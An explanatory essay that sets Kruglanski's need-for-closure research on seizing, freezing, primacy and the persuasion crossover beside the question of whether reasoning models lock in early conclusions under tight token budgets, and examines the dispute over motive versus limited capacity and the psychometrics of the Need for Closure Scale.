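# Seizing and freezing on early conclusions: need for closure in people and in reasoning models under token or time limits

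## What is being compared, and how a reasoning model reaches an answer

Need for closure, a term from social psychology, is the desire for a firm answer to a question rather than continued uncertainty. In *Motivated closing of the mind*, Kruglanski and Webster (1996) proposed that people with a strong need for closure seize on the first cues that could yield an answer, then freeze on the judgment those cues support. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, also work under limits, mostly on how much text they may generate. The question is whether tight limits make them seize and freeze too.

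A manager has twenty minutes to recommend for or against a job candidate. The file opens with a warm reference and a strong work history, while a poor test result and a complaint from a former employer come near the end. The deadline limits how much of the file the manager can read, but need-for-closure theory predicts that even a manager who reads every page will give the reference more weight, and the complaint less, than on a free afternoon.

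OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, includes an example in which a developer asks a model for a short script that transposes a matrix and limits the working and the answer together to 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words. The working can use all 300 tokens, and the developer then pays for a response with no visible answer. Suppose the limit is somewhat larger and the model does produce an answer. It proposes a method in the second sentence of its working, later notes a case that the method gets wrong, and uses the method in the final script anyway. This looks a lot like a manager who read the complaint and recommended the candidate regardless, but we can't tell whether it is the same thing without knowing how the model produced the text.

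### How a reasoning model produces text

Language models process text in tokens, which are pieces as short as a single character or as long as a full word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens are about 75 English words.

A model generates its output one token at a time. Given the text so far, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again. Each new token xₜ therefore depends on the question q and all the tokens already generated, and is drawn from the distribution P(xₜ | q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). In ordinary generation the model cannot delete tokens, so a mistaken line stays in the input for all the tokens that follow, and the model can only add another line that retracts it.

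A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer. It helps because each step becomes input for the next. A model that must give 17 × 24 at once has to produce the right answer in one or two tokens, while a model that first generates "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68" only has to add the two results. A wrong intermediate result also becomes input, so it can cause errors in later steps. Companies often hide the chain of thought from the user, but its tokens still count toward the token limit. OpenAI says a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem, and advises developers who are starting out to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output. The 300 tokens in the matrix example are very few in comparison.

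The reasoning budget is the number of tokens allowed for the chain of thought. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, define it as an upper bound B, where B = 0 means the model answers directly and B = ∞ means it may reason without limit. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* instead describes the token budget for some Claude models as a target. The model may use far fewer tokens, and a separate setting puts a hard limit on total output, including the answer. For newer Claude models, developers choose an effort level instead of a number of tokens, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes that level as soft guidance with no guaranteed token count. The requested budget and the number of tokens used are therefore different quantities. Experiments can also blur this distinction. Hiremath and Hiremath define B as a bound, but they imposed it through instructions such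 as a request for a brief chain of thought of two or three sentences.

### Two places where a cue can be early

For the manager, the early cue is the reference, which came first in the file. For a model, "early cue" can mean two different things. It can be something the question's writer placed early in the question, or a conclusion the model generated near the start of its chain of thought, like the method in the second sentence of the working. The two are easy to confuse because later tokens depend on both, but they call for different experiments and may well have different causes.

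The primacy effect is the tendency for evidence to count for more because it came first. The psychologist Solomon Asch described it in 1946 in work on how people form impressions of others. Kruglanski (2004) points out in *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness* that an item's place in a sequence has no logical bearing on its importance. An experimenter can therefore test for the effect by keeping every item in the candidate's file, reversing the order, and checking whether the verdict moves toward whatever now comes first.

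Anchoring occurs when an irrelevant number or value in a question pulls an estimate toward it. In a well-known procedure from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a roulette wheel produces a number, the experimenter asks whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations is above or below it, and the participant then estimates the true percentage. The estimate tends to lean toward the wheel's number. Anchoring differs from primacy because the number is not evidence and does not have to come before other evidence to have an effect. The experimenter changes only the number in the question.

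Lock-in occurs in the model's own text when an early conclusion makes later text that contradicts it less likely. Hiremath and Hiremath formalize this as the commitment model, which has three steps.

- The model draws a first hypothesis from the distribution that the question induces, h₀ ~ P(· | q).
- It generates reasoning tokens R₁, R₂, … one by one, each from P(Rₜ | q, h₀, R₁, …, Rₜ₋₁).
- It gives an answer and a level of confidence on the basis of the question and the whole chain.

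Hiremath and Hiremath treat the first few tokens of the reasoning as h₀, although no real model draws h₀ as a separate step. They argue that because every later token depends on h₀, tokens that agree with it become more probable and tokens that contradict it become less probable.

The second half of that inference is weaker than the first. Generation makes later tokens depend on h₀, but that dependence need not favour agreement. Training could equally teach a model that a hasty first guess usually precedes a check and a correction, and then generating the guess would make a retraction more likely. Hiremath and Hiremath call the commitment model an idealization and note that real models can revise a hypothesis partway through. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how strong lock-in is, and in which models. For instance, an experimenter could alter the early conclusion in a chain of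 thought, hold the question fixed, and let the model continue from there.

Need-for-closure theory gives primacy and anchoring in people a common explanation. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, hypothesized that both are cases of "epistemic freezing", in which a person becomes less aware of competing hypotheses and inconsistent evidence, and that both should increase with time pressure. This makes sense for the manager, who forms an impression from the reference before seeing the complaint, so the complaint has to change an existing judgment.

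By contrast, a model answering a question about the same file has the entire file in its input before it generates its first token. If the order of the pages affects its verdict, the reason cannot be that the model had already written a conclusion when the complaint arrived. Lock-in seems closer to freezing, because the model writes a conclusion first and contrary considerations come up afterwards. But a model could show strong lock-in and no primacy effect, or the reverse, and the theory that links primacy to anchoring in people is no reason to expect lock-in and primacy to occur together in a model. Evidence about the order of facts in a prompt should not count as evidence about whether a model can abandon its own first idea.

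### The argument for a shared mechanism

The argument that hurried people and tightly limited models do the same thing needs five premises:

1. In people, pressure for an answer raises a motive for closure, and this motive gives early cues more weight and later evidence less.
2. A tight reasoning budget puts a model under comparable pressure.
3. Models settle on their answers early.
4. Conclusions on which a model has settled resist correction.
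5. Tighter limits strengthen both the early settling and the resistance.

Conclusion: the mechanism that makes people seize and freeze is also at work in reasoning models.

Premise 1 is a claim in psychology. Kruglanski expects a deadline to raise the need for closure because having an answer lets a person act in time. The word "motive" is disputed because a hurried person also has less capacity to think, and psychologists disagree about which of the two leads people to settle on early conclusions.

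To test premise 3, that models settle early, we need to find out what a model would answer before it has finished reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut a chain of thought at successive points and make the model reply at once. Each reply is a forced answer, and the series of replies is the answer trajectory. A model has settled early if the forced answer, right or wrong, stops changing well before the chain of thought ends. Datta and colleagues suggest that the text after this point may be explanation of a decision already made. That would be wasteful, but it would not by itself be a bias, because on an easy question the answer is plain after a line or two and any competent reasoner would settle there.

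A similar point applies to premise 4, because a correct conclusion ought to survive a poor objection. Resistance resembles freezing only when the model keeps a conclusion despite text that should have overturned it, as when it finds a case that its method gets wrong but still uses the method in the final script.

Premises 3 and 4 could both be true while premise 2, premise 5 and the conclusion are all false. A model might settle on an answer within its first hundred tokens and almost never change it afterwards, whether its budget is 500 tokens or 50,000. It would settle early and resist correction, but pressure would explain neither habit because the budget makes no difference. Both would come from training and from the dependence of each token on the ones before it, which are present at any budget. The claim about deadlines is that the same manager gives the early pages more weight at twenty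 to five than on a free afternoon. A manager who jumps to conclusions equally fast on both occasions may have a strong need for closure as a lasting trait, but this behaviour is no evidence that the deadline had an effect.

Premise 2, that a tight budget amounts to pressure, is doubtful for a more basic reason. A deadline affects the manager because the manager knows about it and wants to meet it. A ceiling that only stops generation at token 300 doesn't change the probabilities of the earlier tokens. A budget or effort level can change them, because Anthropic inserts the value into the prompt, where it can influence later tokens like any other text. Even then, the model may only have learned in training to produce shorter reasoning when the value is low, without anything like the manager's wish to be done with the question.

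Premise 5, that tighter limits strengthen the effect, is easy to confuse with the simpler fact that a shorter chain of thought leaves fewer tokens for correcting mistakes. If a model usually catches a certain mistake around token 900, a cut at token 500 will leave the mistake in the answer, and the tight limit will seem to have made it harder to correct. The model is then like the manager who never reached the complaint. For freezing, the early conclusion would have to be harder to dislodge under a tighter limit even when the chain so far and the contrary evidence that follows are the same.

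The commitment model implies the opposite. Hiremath and Hiremath argue that correction becomes less likely as the chain grows, because more and more of the text supports h₀. Lock-in should then be worst in the long chains that a large budget allows. If so, one of the main reasons to believe premise 4 is also a reason to doubt premise 5.

Even all five premises together would not prove the conclusion. They would show that people and models behave similarly under somewhat similar conditions, but similar behaviour can have different causes. The proposed cause in people is that they want closure and find it unpleasant to lack it. A model could meet premises 2 to 5, read as statements about budgets and outputs, without having anything that functions like that desire or discomfort.

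## Need for closure in people: urgency and permanence

Premise 1, that pressure makes people seize and freeze by raising a motive for closure, comes from a theory in which closing one's mind is normal and often useful. A person could always look for more evidence, so anyone who acts on a belief has stopped looking at some point. Kruglanski argues in *The Need for Closure* that people who never stopped could not form a judgment or make a decision. The theory is meant to explain why the same person stops sooner on some occasions than on others, and what happens to the evidence that arrives afterwards.

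### What raises and lowers the need

Kruglanski and Webster treat the need for closure as both a lasting trait, which a questionnaire can measure, and a state that comes and goes with circumstances. Its strength depends on what a person expects to gain or lose by having an answer. In shorthand:

need for closure = (benefits of having an answer + costs of lacking one) − (benefits of staying undecided + costs of committing)

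The theory has no units for these quantities, so the formula shows only whether each one raises or lowers the result. If the result is negative, the person wants to avoid closure and tends to put off a decision.

An answer lets a person meet a deadline, and it also ends the work of thinking. Kruglanski therefore expects the need for closure to rise whenever thinking is hard or unpleasant, for instance when the person is tired or drunk, the room is noisy, or the task is dull. It should also rise when people whose approval matters admire decisiveness, and even when someone just has to give a verdict.

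Kruglanski assumes that conditions such as deadlines, noise and fatigue all work through the same need and should therefore have the same effects on judgment. If noise made people cling to first impressions and deadlines did not, that would count against the theory. The assumption also lets experimenters study the need with whichever pressure is easiest to produce in a laboratory. The drawback is that these conditions may also leave people less able to think.

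People feel less need for closure when they worry about making a serious mistake. Kruglanski calls this worry fear of invalidity, and experimenters often produce it by making participants accountable, so that they expect someone to evaluate their judgment or ask them to justify it. Enjoying a task also reduces the need for closure. A statistician who enjoys working on a problem more than having the answer may respond to a simple question with a long analysis. People may also avoid closure when any conclusion could have bad consequences. Someone whose two friends have quarrelled may avoid deciding who is right because either judgment could end a friendship.

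Fear of a mistake doesn't always keep people open-minded, though. If the manager completely trusts the judgment of whoever wrote the warm reference in the candidate's file, worry about a bad hire is a reason to accept the reference at once. Kruglanski allows for this case, so accountability should reduce freezing only when the person sees a real chance that the first answer is wrong. He also assumes that people don't notice the need for closure affecting their thinking. Hurried people may know they are in a hurry but still feel they have considered about the right amount of evidence. Asking them whether they considered too little is therefore a poor test, and most of the experiments measure their judgments instead.

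So far "closure" has meant any firm answer. A college admissions officer who looks up an applicant's test score wants to know the score, whether high or low, while the applicant's mother wants it to be high. Kruglanski calls the officer's desire a need for nonspecific closure and the mother's a need for specific closure. In a 1992 experiment on specific closure, the psychologists Ditto and Lopez told some participants that a medical test showed they had a fictitious enzyme deficiency, and told others that they didn't have it. Participants who got the bad news took longer to decide that the test had finished. If they had only wanted an answer, both groups should have taken about equally long.

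This makes changing the order of the evidence especially useful for testing whether someone wants a particular conclusion or just wants to reach one. A manager who hopes to hire the candidate will play down the complaint wherever it appears in the file, but one who just wants to finish will play down whatever comes late, including the reference if it is moved to the back.

*Motivated Thinking*, a review of research on how desires affect reasoning, similarly divides motives into directional and nondirectional. It counts both the wish to be accurate and the wish for a clear decision as nondirectional. Neither favours a particular answer, but they usually have opposite effects, because fear of error prolongs the search and need for closure shortens it.

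### Urgency, permanence and crystallization

The theory derives urgency and permanence from the assumption that people with a strong need for closure find it unpleasant to be without an answer. Roets (2007), in *The need for closure concept disclosed*, quotes Kruglanski and Webster's view that the need can "induce negative affect when closure is threatened or undermined", and positive feelings when a person attains closure. People want to end the discomfort quickly (urgency), which leads to seizing, and to keep it from coming back (permanence), which leads to freezing. Permanence should also make people prefer answers that will last, so a manager under pressure would sooner conclude "she is unreliable" than "she was late that month".

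Kruglanski argues that people need some supporting evidence to form even a nonspecific closure, so a person who badly wants an answer looks for evidence eagerly and seizes on the first that will do. In that respect seizing is a kind of open-mindedness, though the same need later makes the person closed-minded.

Suppose a colleague looks in while the manager is on page one of the file and has no view yet. The colleague's remark that the candidate is brilliant should carry more weight under a deadline than on a free afternoon, because it offers a quick way to an answer. If the colleague makes the same remark ten minutes later, after the manager has decided against the candidate, it should carry less weight under a deadline than on a free afternoon. The manager is under deadline pressure both times, but by the second the manager's tentative impression has become a belief, a change the theory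 calls crystallization.

A theory that predicts openness before a belief crystallizes and resistance afterward could fit almost any result, unless researchers can tell whether the belief has crystallized without looking at how the person responds to new evidence. Confidence is one possible sign. In 1960, Zajonc and Morrissette had people estimate the number of bomb craters in aerial photographs, then changed the photographs or passed on estimates that supposedly came from experts. People who had been very sure of their estimates changed them only if they became less sure, which suggests that certainty and resistance go together. But as Kruglanski points out, they did not manipulate or measure need for closure, so they could not show that this need has opposite effects on firm and tentative beliefs.

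### Time pressure, fatigue and early evidence

The earliest experiments tested whether pressure gives early cues more influence over the final judgment. Kruglanski and Freund ran three of them, with 200 high school students and 144 women training to be teachers. They varied the time pressure on participants and how much reason participants had to fear that someone would evaluate their judgment and find it wrong.

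One experiment measured the primacy effect in impressions of a person as the average rating when the favourable facts came first minus the average when the same facts came in the opposite order. If a deadline simply put people in a bad mood, both averages would fall equally and the difference would not change. Kruglanski reports that the primacy effect grew under time pressure and shrank when participants were accountable.

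Another of the 1983 experiments found the same pattern in ethnic stereotyping. A stereotype gives people a judgment about a stranger before they know anything about that person, so it can act as a very early cue.

Kruglanski and Freund's anchoring experiment used choices between simple and compound events. Suppose 80 per cent of the balls in a bag are red, and a participant must say whether drawing four reds in a row, with replacement, is more likely than getting heads on one coin toss. The probability of four reds is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so heads is more likely. But people tend to start from 80 per cent and adjust downward too little, so they overestimate the chance of four reds. When only one red is needed, they tend to guess too low. If 20 per cent of the balls are red, the chance of at least one red in four draws is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59, but people who start from 20 per cent tend not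 to adjust upward enough. In the experiment, time pressure increased both kinds of error and accountability reduced them.

Unlike the number in the roulette-wheel procedure, the 80 per cent is relevant to the question, and a sensible person might well begin with it. The experiment is therefore evidence that people under pressure adjust less from a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't show that pressure makes them more vulnerable to irrelevant numbers. Kruglanski himself expects need for closure to matter much less when the anchor is implausible.

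Kruglanski and Freund also predicted that time pressure would affect people who feared evaluation more than people who did not. This follows from treating the need for closure as a balance between reasons to settle on an answer and reasons to keep looking. People with nothing to lose by a mistake have little reason to keep an open mind, so they may freeze early even without a deadline. Those who fear a mistake would otherwise keep looking, so a deadline can cut their search short.

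Participants under a deadline might give late evidence little weight because they had no time to take it in. Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen (1985), in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, reported three further experiments, only one of which used time pressure. The other two raised the need for closure by asking for a single overall judgment of the person instead of separate judgments on several dimensions. The experimenters raised the fear of error through either the prospect of evaluation or the harm that a wrong judgment could do to the person being judged. In all three experiments, primacy was stronger when the need for closure was high and weaker when the fear of error was high, so a shortage of time cannot fully explain the effect.

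In 1991, Heaton and Kruglanski studied time pressure again, asking 58 people to predict how well a job candidate would do. Participants relied more on early information when time pressure was high. Introverts did so more than extraverts under high pressure, but the two did not differ under low pressure. Dividing 58 people by both personality and time pressure leaves only about fifteen in each group, so the difference between introverts and extraverts needs more evidence.

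Fatigue had a similar effect to deadlines. In *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996) asked psychology students to play personnel managers making a hiring decision, either around an ordinary class or just after a long final examination. The tired students showed stronger primacy effects than the others, but the difference disappeared when students were accountable for their impressions. The students also saw a list of documents about the candidate, including a CV, references and transcripts, with the number of pages in each, and chose what to read. Kruglanski reports that the tired students asked for fewer pages, and that accountable students asked for more than those who were not accountable.

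The accountability result suggests that the tired students could still use late evidence when they had a reason to. But examinations are stressful as well as tiring, and students who have just finished one may be keen to leave, which would raise their need for closure even if they were not tired. Webster and colleagues also acknowledge that depleted mental capacity could explain the effect.

### What people do differently when they want closure

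Experiments in which people control their own search show more closely how early cues come to dominate. Mayseless and Kruglanski ran two in 1987, raising the need for closure without a deadline, noise or fatigue. They told some participants that intelligence and mental concentration go with clear-cut opinions, which makes having an opinion more attractive. Participants then tried to identify barely visible digits on a screen and could view each one as often as they liked. Those who had been told about clear-cut opinions took the fewest looks. Those who were told to be accurate and were offered a reward for getting nine out of ten digits right took the most, and a control group fell in between.

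In the other experiment, participants looked at enlarged photographs, taken from odd angles, of parts of everyday objects such as a comb or a toothbrush. They listed everything each object might be. Again, people with a raised need for closure listed fewer possibilities than the control group, and people with a motive to avoid closure listed more.

Thinking of fewer possibilities can make a person more confident. Someone who has only one explanation in mind has nothing to compare it with, and may feel certain of it for that reason alone. Kruglanski reports that people were more confident of their judgments when studies raised their need for closure through time pressure, noise, dull tasks or praise for clear opinions. He proposes that they stop generating alternatives early and become confident as a result, rather than committing first and then dismissing the alternatives.

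Having few alternatives in mind also affects which questions people ask. Suppose someone wants to know whether a stranger is an architect. Creativity and an interest in visual beauty are typical of architects, but also of painters. Asking about mathematical ability would help tell the two apart, but the person has to have thought of painters to see why. Kruglanski and Mayseless found in 1988 that people with a high need for closure preferred to ask about typical features, while people who wanted to avoid closure preferred to ask about features that distinguish one profession from another. Asking about typical features can produce a lot of support for an early idea without testing it against alternatives.

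None of this depends on the early idea being hostile, flattering or wrong. Donna Webster showed this in 1993 with experiments on the correspondence bias, the tendency to explain what people do by their attitudes or character and to underrate their situation. Participants heard a speech against student exchange programmes and judged what the speaker really thought, in some cases knowing that the speaker had had little choice about which side to take. Webster promised some participants a comedy video afterwards to make them eager to finish, and told others that a lecture on multivariate statistics would follow. The bias was stronger in people expecting the comedy and weaker in those expecting the lecture.

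In a further experiment, Webster arranged the task so that the situation, instead of the speaker's attitude, was the first explanation to come to mind. Kruglanski reports that the pattern reversed completely, with people eager to finish now less prone to the bias. This makes more sense if such people stay with whichever explanation comes first than if wanting closure simply makes them worse judges of character, which should have increased the bias here too.

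### The crossover in persuasion

Researchers cannot tell from a large primacy effect whether people are seizing or freezing, because an early cue will dominate the final judgment if people accept it too readily, defend it too stubbornly afterwards, or both. A primacy effect also cannot show that need for closure ever makes people more open to another person's view. In 1993, Kruglanski, Webster and Klem designed two persuasion experiments to test this possibility.

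Each participant worked with a partner who was secretly the experimenters' assistant. The experimenters described the study as research on how juries work and gave the participant the basic facts of a civil suit involving an airline and a lumber company. Half the participants also received a legal analysis that supported one side clearly enough for them to form a fairly definite opinion. The other half had only the facts, and so had a much weaker basis for any opinion. To raise the need for closure, the experimenters ran a noisy printer for some participants in each half and left it off for the others.

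Participants read the materials and wrote down their verdict, or at least their hunch. They then discussed the case with the partner, who always argued the opposite side. The experimenters measured how far each participant moved towards the partner's view.

On average, people who had read the legal analysis moved less towards their partner's view in noise than in quiet, while people who had only the facts moved more. The theory predicts both results, because noise should make people freeze on an opinion they already have, or seize on their partner's view if they don't have one yet.

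The second experiment used the trait questionnaire instead of the printer, and compared people with a high and a low need for closure. It produced the same reversal.

| Comparison | Participants with the legal analysis | Participants with only the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Noise compared with quiet | Harder to persuade | Easier to persuade, and argued for less time |
| High trait need compared with low | Harder to persuade, and argued more | Easier to persuade, and argued less |

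This crossover is the theory's most distinctive prediction because simpler ideas about pressure predict a change in only one direction. If noise distracts people from what their partner says, irritates them, or makes them closed-minded in general, they should be harder to persuade whether or not they have read the analysis. If people under noise give in just to end the discussion, they should be easier to persuade in both groups. Need-for-closure theory predicts that the direction depends on whether the person already has a firm opinion.

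The important comparison in the crossover is between noise and quiet among people who had read the same materials. Greater stubbornness among people with a legal analysis would be unsurprising on its own, because they have better reasons for their view and should give way less even in a quiet room.

In the questionnaire experiment, people with a high need for closure argued *more* than others when they had the legal analysis. This fits the theory, which predicts that people with a strong need for closure will put effort into keeping a settled opinion. Agreeing with their partner would have taken less effort, but it would have meant giving up that opinion.

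One weakness of the design, however, is that the legal analysis, which may have made opinions firmer, was also expert advice. Noise may lead people to rely on whatever advice takes the least thought to use, which would be the analysis for those who had it and the partner's opinion for the rest. That would produce the same crossover even if no belief had crystallized. The questionnaire experiment has the same problem because it used the same materials. A better test would make some participants' opinions firm without giving them advice, for example by having them defend their first hunch in public before the discussion.

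In 2002, Vermeir, Van Kenhove and Hendrickx looked for crystallization by having participants repeatedly choose a brand of detergent or margarine in a simulated shop. They defined the crystallization point as the moment after which a shopper used the same rule, such as going by price, for all the remaining choices. Fewer shoppers with a low need for closure reached that point than shoppers with a high need. Those with a high need looked at more product information before the point than after it, while those with a low need showed no such difference.

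An advantage of this measure is that researchers don't have to assume which participants hold a firm opinion. The crystallization point, like the point at which a model's forced answers stop changing, can only be found afterwards, from the whole series of choices. The result fits the theory, but anyone who has found a rule that works would probably also seek less information after that point. Support for the theory therefore rests mostly on the contrast with low-need shoppers. Fewer of them reached the crystallization point, so a real difference among them would have been harder to detect.

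Kruglanski infers from the crossover that people with a high need for closure may be obedient followers on new questions, where a leader's view gives them an answer, but very hard to persuade on questions they have already settled. He also predicts the opposite pattern in people who want to avoid closure. They should resist new information while the evidence is comfortably ambiguous and welcome it once a definite conclusion seems likely. He derives this prediction from the theory, and the 1993 experiments did not try to create a desire to avoid closure.

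### How far others have repeated the results

Stronger primacy under pressure is the best supported of these findings. Researchers have produced it with deadlines, fatigue and requests for a single overall judgment, and have also found it in people with high scores on the trait questionnaire. A common need would explain why primacy is stronger in all these cases. But Kruglanski was an author of all these studies, and at least some of the samples were small. Many small psychology experiments from those decades have shown weaker effects, or none, when other researchers repeated them with more people.

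In a 1998 study, Houghton and Kardes had participants estimate the market shares of several companies, then told them that one company, HON Industries, was changing its strategy, for instance by spending more on research. If HON's share rises, the combined share of its rivals has to fall. People often fail to lower their estimates for the rivals, and participants with a high need for closure made this error to a greater degree. The error was smaller when participants saw seven rivals rather than three, perhaps because a longer list makes the alternatives harder to overlook. This supports the idea that people who want closure concentrate on one possibility and neglect the rest, but it provides little evidence about the effects of deadlines or about resistance to later evidence.

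The crossover is the prediction that most distinguishes the theory from its rivals, but it is also one of the least tested. The direct evidence consists of the two mock-jury experiments, and the shopping study offers less direct support. As of late 2026, there appears to be no independent replication, published failure to replicate or meta-analysis of the crossover.

The meta-analysis by Baldner and Pierro (2024), *“Closing” on Group-Centrism*, examined whether people with a high need for closure care more about moral values that hold groups together, such as loyalty and respect for authority. After adjustments for differences between studies and for small samples, the correlation was 0.32 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.38). For values that protect individuals, such as fairness, it was 0.13. These correlations do not measure whether noise and deadlines affect how people treat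 late evidence, so they cannot replace the missing replications.

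## Motive or limited capacity: the dispute over the human evidence

Noise in the office could make the manager neglect the complaint in two ways. It makes thinking unpleasant, so the manager may want to be done with the file. It also takes up attention, so the manager may try to weigh the complaint properly and fail. Need-for-closure theory relies on the wish to be done. If lost attention explains the experiments equally well, they give little support to premise 1, that pressure makes people seize and freeze by increasing their desire for closure.

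### Why both explanations predict primacy

The first facts about a stranger are easy to take in because there is nothing to compare them with. A later fact that conflicts with the impression takes more work because the reader has to keep both in mind and reconcile them. Anything that reduces attention should therefore reduce the influence of late, conflicting evidence most. On this capacity account, primacy should grow under noise, fatigue and deadlines, even in people who would be happy to stay undecided. They should also think of fewer alternatives and rely more on stereotypes, because thinking of alternatives also takes effort.

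Kruglanski and Webster accept that these conditions reduce capacity as well as raising the need for closure. They considered that capacity and motivation might vary independently, or that a loss of capacity might itself create the motive, because a person who finds thinking harder has more reason to want to finish. Roets reports that Kruglanski and his colleagues prefer the second, causal account, in which noise reduces capacity, thinking becomes harder, the need for closure rises, and primacy follows. The dispute is then over whether reduced capacity leads to primacy only by raising the need for closure, or does so directly.

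Many results fit either explanation. In 1998, Schultz and Searleman gave people water-jar puzzles, in which solvers tend to learn one method and keep using it. People with a strong liking for structure were more likely to do this, but only under stress. The stress came from time pressure, which might have strengthened a motive these people already had or left them with too little attention to look for another method.

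The effect of accountability seems to favour the motive account. Tired students showed no extra primacy when they expected to justify their impressions, and wanting to be right can't restore lost attention. But Kruglanski and Webster also propose that capacity and motivation multiply, which weakens this argument. Suppose the evidence a person processes equals capacity times effort, and a fair reading of the file takes 40 units. A rested student with a capacity of 10 needs an effort of 4. A tired student with a capacity of 5 who makes the same effort processes only 20 units and neglects the later pages. Accountability could raise the tired student's effort to 8 and remove the primacy effect, even if fatigue had reduced only capacity. The result shows that tired students could make more effort, but it doesn't explain why they did so only when they expected to justify their impressions.

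Experiments that raise the motive without adding load, for example by praising clear-cut opinions or promising a comedy video afterwards, are more useful. The persuasion crossover also helps, because people with a high need for closure argued more when they had a firm opinion, and a shortage of capacity should make arguing harder. Researchers can also study the motive alone with a questionnaire, because someone can have a strong need for closure in a quiet room with no deadline.

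### The Need for Closure Scale

Webster and Kruglanski (1994), in *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure*, introduced the questionnaire that most of this research uses. People rate how much they agree with statements about themselves, and the statements fall into five groups, called facets.

| Facet | What a high scorer reports |
|---|---|
| Preference for order | Liking to keep everything in its place |
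| Preference for predictability | Disliking situations without knowing what to expect |
| Decisiveness | Usually seeing the best solution to a problem very quickly |
| Discomfort with ambiguity | Disliking uncertain situations |
| Closed-mindedness | Seldom consulting many opinions before forming a view |

Webster and Kruglanski treat the need for closure as a latent variable, which researchers infer from people's answers on a scale. They found that the scale separated groups they expected to differ in the need, and that high scorers showed effects like those of situational pressure. Scores correlated only modestly with intelligence. If high scorers rely on early evidence without being less able, a motive can produce primacy by itself.

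That argument works only if the scale measures a motive. In 1997, Neuberg, Judice and West argued that it measures at least two things. If all five facets expressed one need, people who scored high on any of them should tend to score high on the rest. Four facets fit this pattern, but decisiveness did not. The researchers called what the four shared a need for simple structure, and suggested that this need might reflect freezing and decisiveness might reflect seizing. They also objected that the scale overlapped too much with an existing questionnaire, the Personal Need for Structure Scale, to count as measuring something new.

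The dispute matters for anyone who uses the total score. Someone who hates uncertainty but can never make up their mind will score high on discomfort with ambiguity and low on decisiveness, and so get a middling total. This combination is common. Roets found negative correlations between the two facets (−0.27 and −0.20) in two samples totalling 834 Belgian students.

Kruglanski, Atash and colleagues (1997), in *Psychological theory testing versus psychometric nay saying*, replied that the overlap with the older questionnaire was to be expected because both measure the same need. They denied having claimed that the scale had a single dimension, and argued that the total score didn't require one. In their view, the total should be judged by whether it predicted the outcomes expected from the theory.

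This is a reasonable defence of the total score as a predictor. It helps less with the dispute over capacity, because a total can predict primacy very well while mixing a motive with something else. Later studies with Kruglanski as a co-author also favoured two factors. Mannetti, Pierro and colleagues (2002), in *A cross-cultural study of the need for cognitive closure scale*, found that a two-factor model fitted best, and Kossowska, Van Hiel and colleagues (2002), in *The Need for Cognitive Closure Scale*, preferred two factors for their Polish, Flemish and Korean samples.

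### Separating ability from need

Mannetti and her colleagues noticed that the decisiveness statements describe how quickly a person can decide more than how much the person wants to. Someone who usually sees the best solution quickly may simply be good at solving problems. Roets and his supervisor, Alain Van Hiel, therefore wrote six new statements about wanting to decide quickly, such as "I would rather make a decision quickly than sleep over it."

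Roets and Van Hiel compared the old and new statements in 164 students, who also rated their own ability to reach clear conclusions. This ability rating correlated at 0.56 with the old decisiveness score but at only 0.11 with the new one. Both scores predicted how quickly students settled on answers in laboratory tasks. Once the researchers took the ability rating into account, the old score added nothing significant, while the new one explained a further 5 per cent of the differences between students. When they put the new statements into the full scale, a model with one underlying need fitted better than one with two separate dimensions.

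So Neuberg and his colleagues were right that the original scale mixed two things, but the mixture seems to have come from the wording of one facet. Their suggestion about seizing and freezing fared worse when Roets, Van Hiel and Ilse Cornelis tested it with tasks designed to measure the two separately. The measures of seizing were how long students spent on probability questions too hard to work out in their heads, how long they took to name a digit flashed too fast to see, and how many times they looked through the options for a word puzzle with no correct answer. For freezing, students rated how much they liked someone described by one trait, then again after learning a second trait. Students who freeze should change their rating less, leave it unchanged more often, and spend less time on the second judgment.

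Decisiveness and the need for structure each predicted both seizing and freezing. Together they explained about 15 per cent of the differences in seizing and 8 per cent in freezing. This study used the old decisiveness statements, so part of the link may come from ability. Even so, it does not support using one group of facets to measure seizing and the other to measure freezing. Pierro and Kruglanski's 2005 revision of the test was designed to measure the two tendencies separately. *Psychometric Properties of the Need for Cognitive Closure Scale* (2025), a study of the revised test in Peru, describes seven statements about urgency and seven about permanence.

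Another experiment by Roets and Van Hiel compared load and motive more directly. Thirty-nine students memorized four or eight letters, judged how much they liked a person described by one trait, and then wrote the letters down. Before some trials the experimenters said that the judgment mattered most, and before others that the memory task did. When memory mattered most, students had a reason to finish the judgment quickly, and they took 3.7 seconds over it instead of 5.1. Having more letters to remember raised the average from 3.9 to 4.9 seconds. Motive and load changed speed in opposite directions, so they can't be the same thing. Students with high scores on the new statements were also faster than low scorers when the judgment mattered most, and the number of letters did not significantly change this pattern. The sample was small, though, and the task involved no late evidence that students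 could neglect.

### What noise and deadlines do to effort and accuracy

Roets and his colleagues next tried to measure how much of the effect of pressure comes from motive and how much from limited capacity. Eighty-four students did a version of Mayseless and Kruglanski's digit task, in which each digit appeared for 20 to 50 milliseconds. The researchers measured effort by the number of looks students asked for, and performance by the share of correct answers. Some students worked under time pressure, some heard a dull beep, some expected to be evaluated, and a control group faced none of these conditions.

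In the control group, students took more looks as the digits became harder to see, but gave up sooner when the task was impossible. Students who expected an evaluation did much the same. Under noise or time pressure, the number of looks did not rise significantly with difficulty. This fits a lower willingness to make an effort, although the students under time pressure, unlike those in the noise group, were told to answer as fast as possible and may just have been following instructions.

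The accuracy results also suggest a loss of capacity. On the easiest digits, the control group got 93 per cent right, compared with 84 per cent under time pressure and 80 per cent under noise. The groups did not differ significantly in how many times they looked at these digits, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain the errors.

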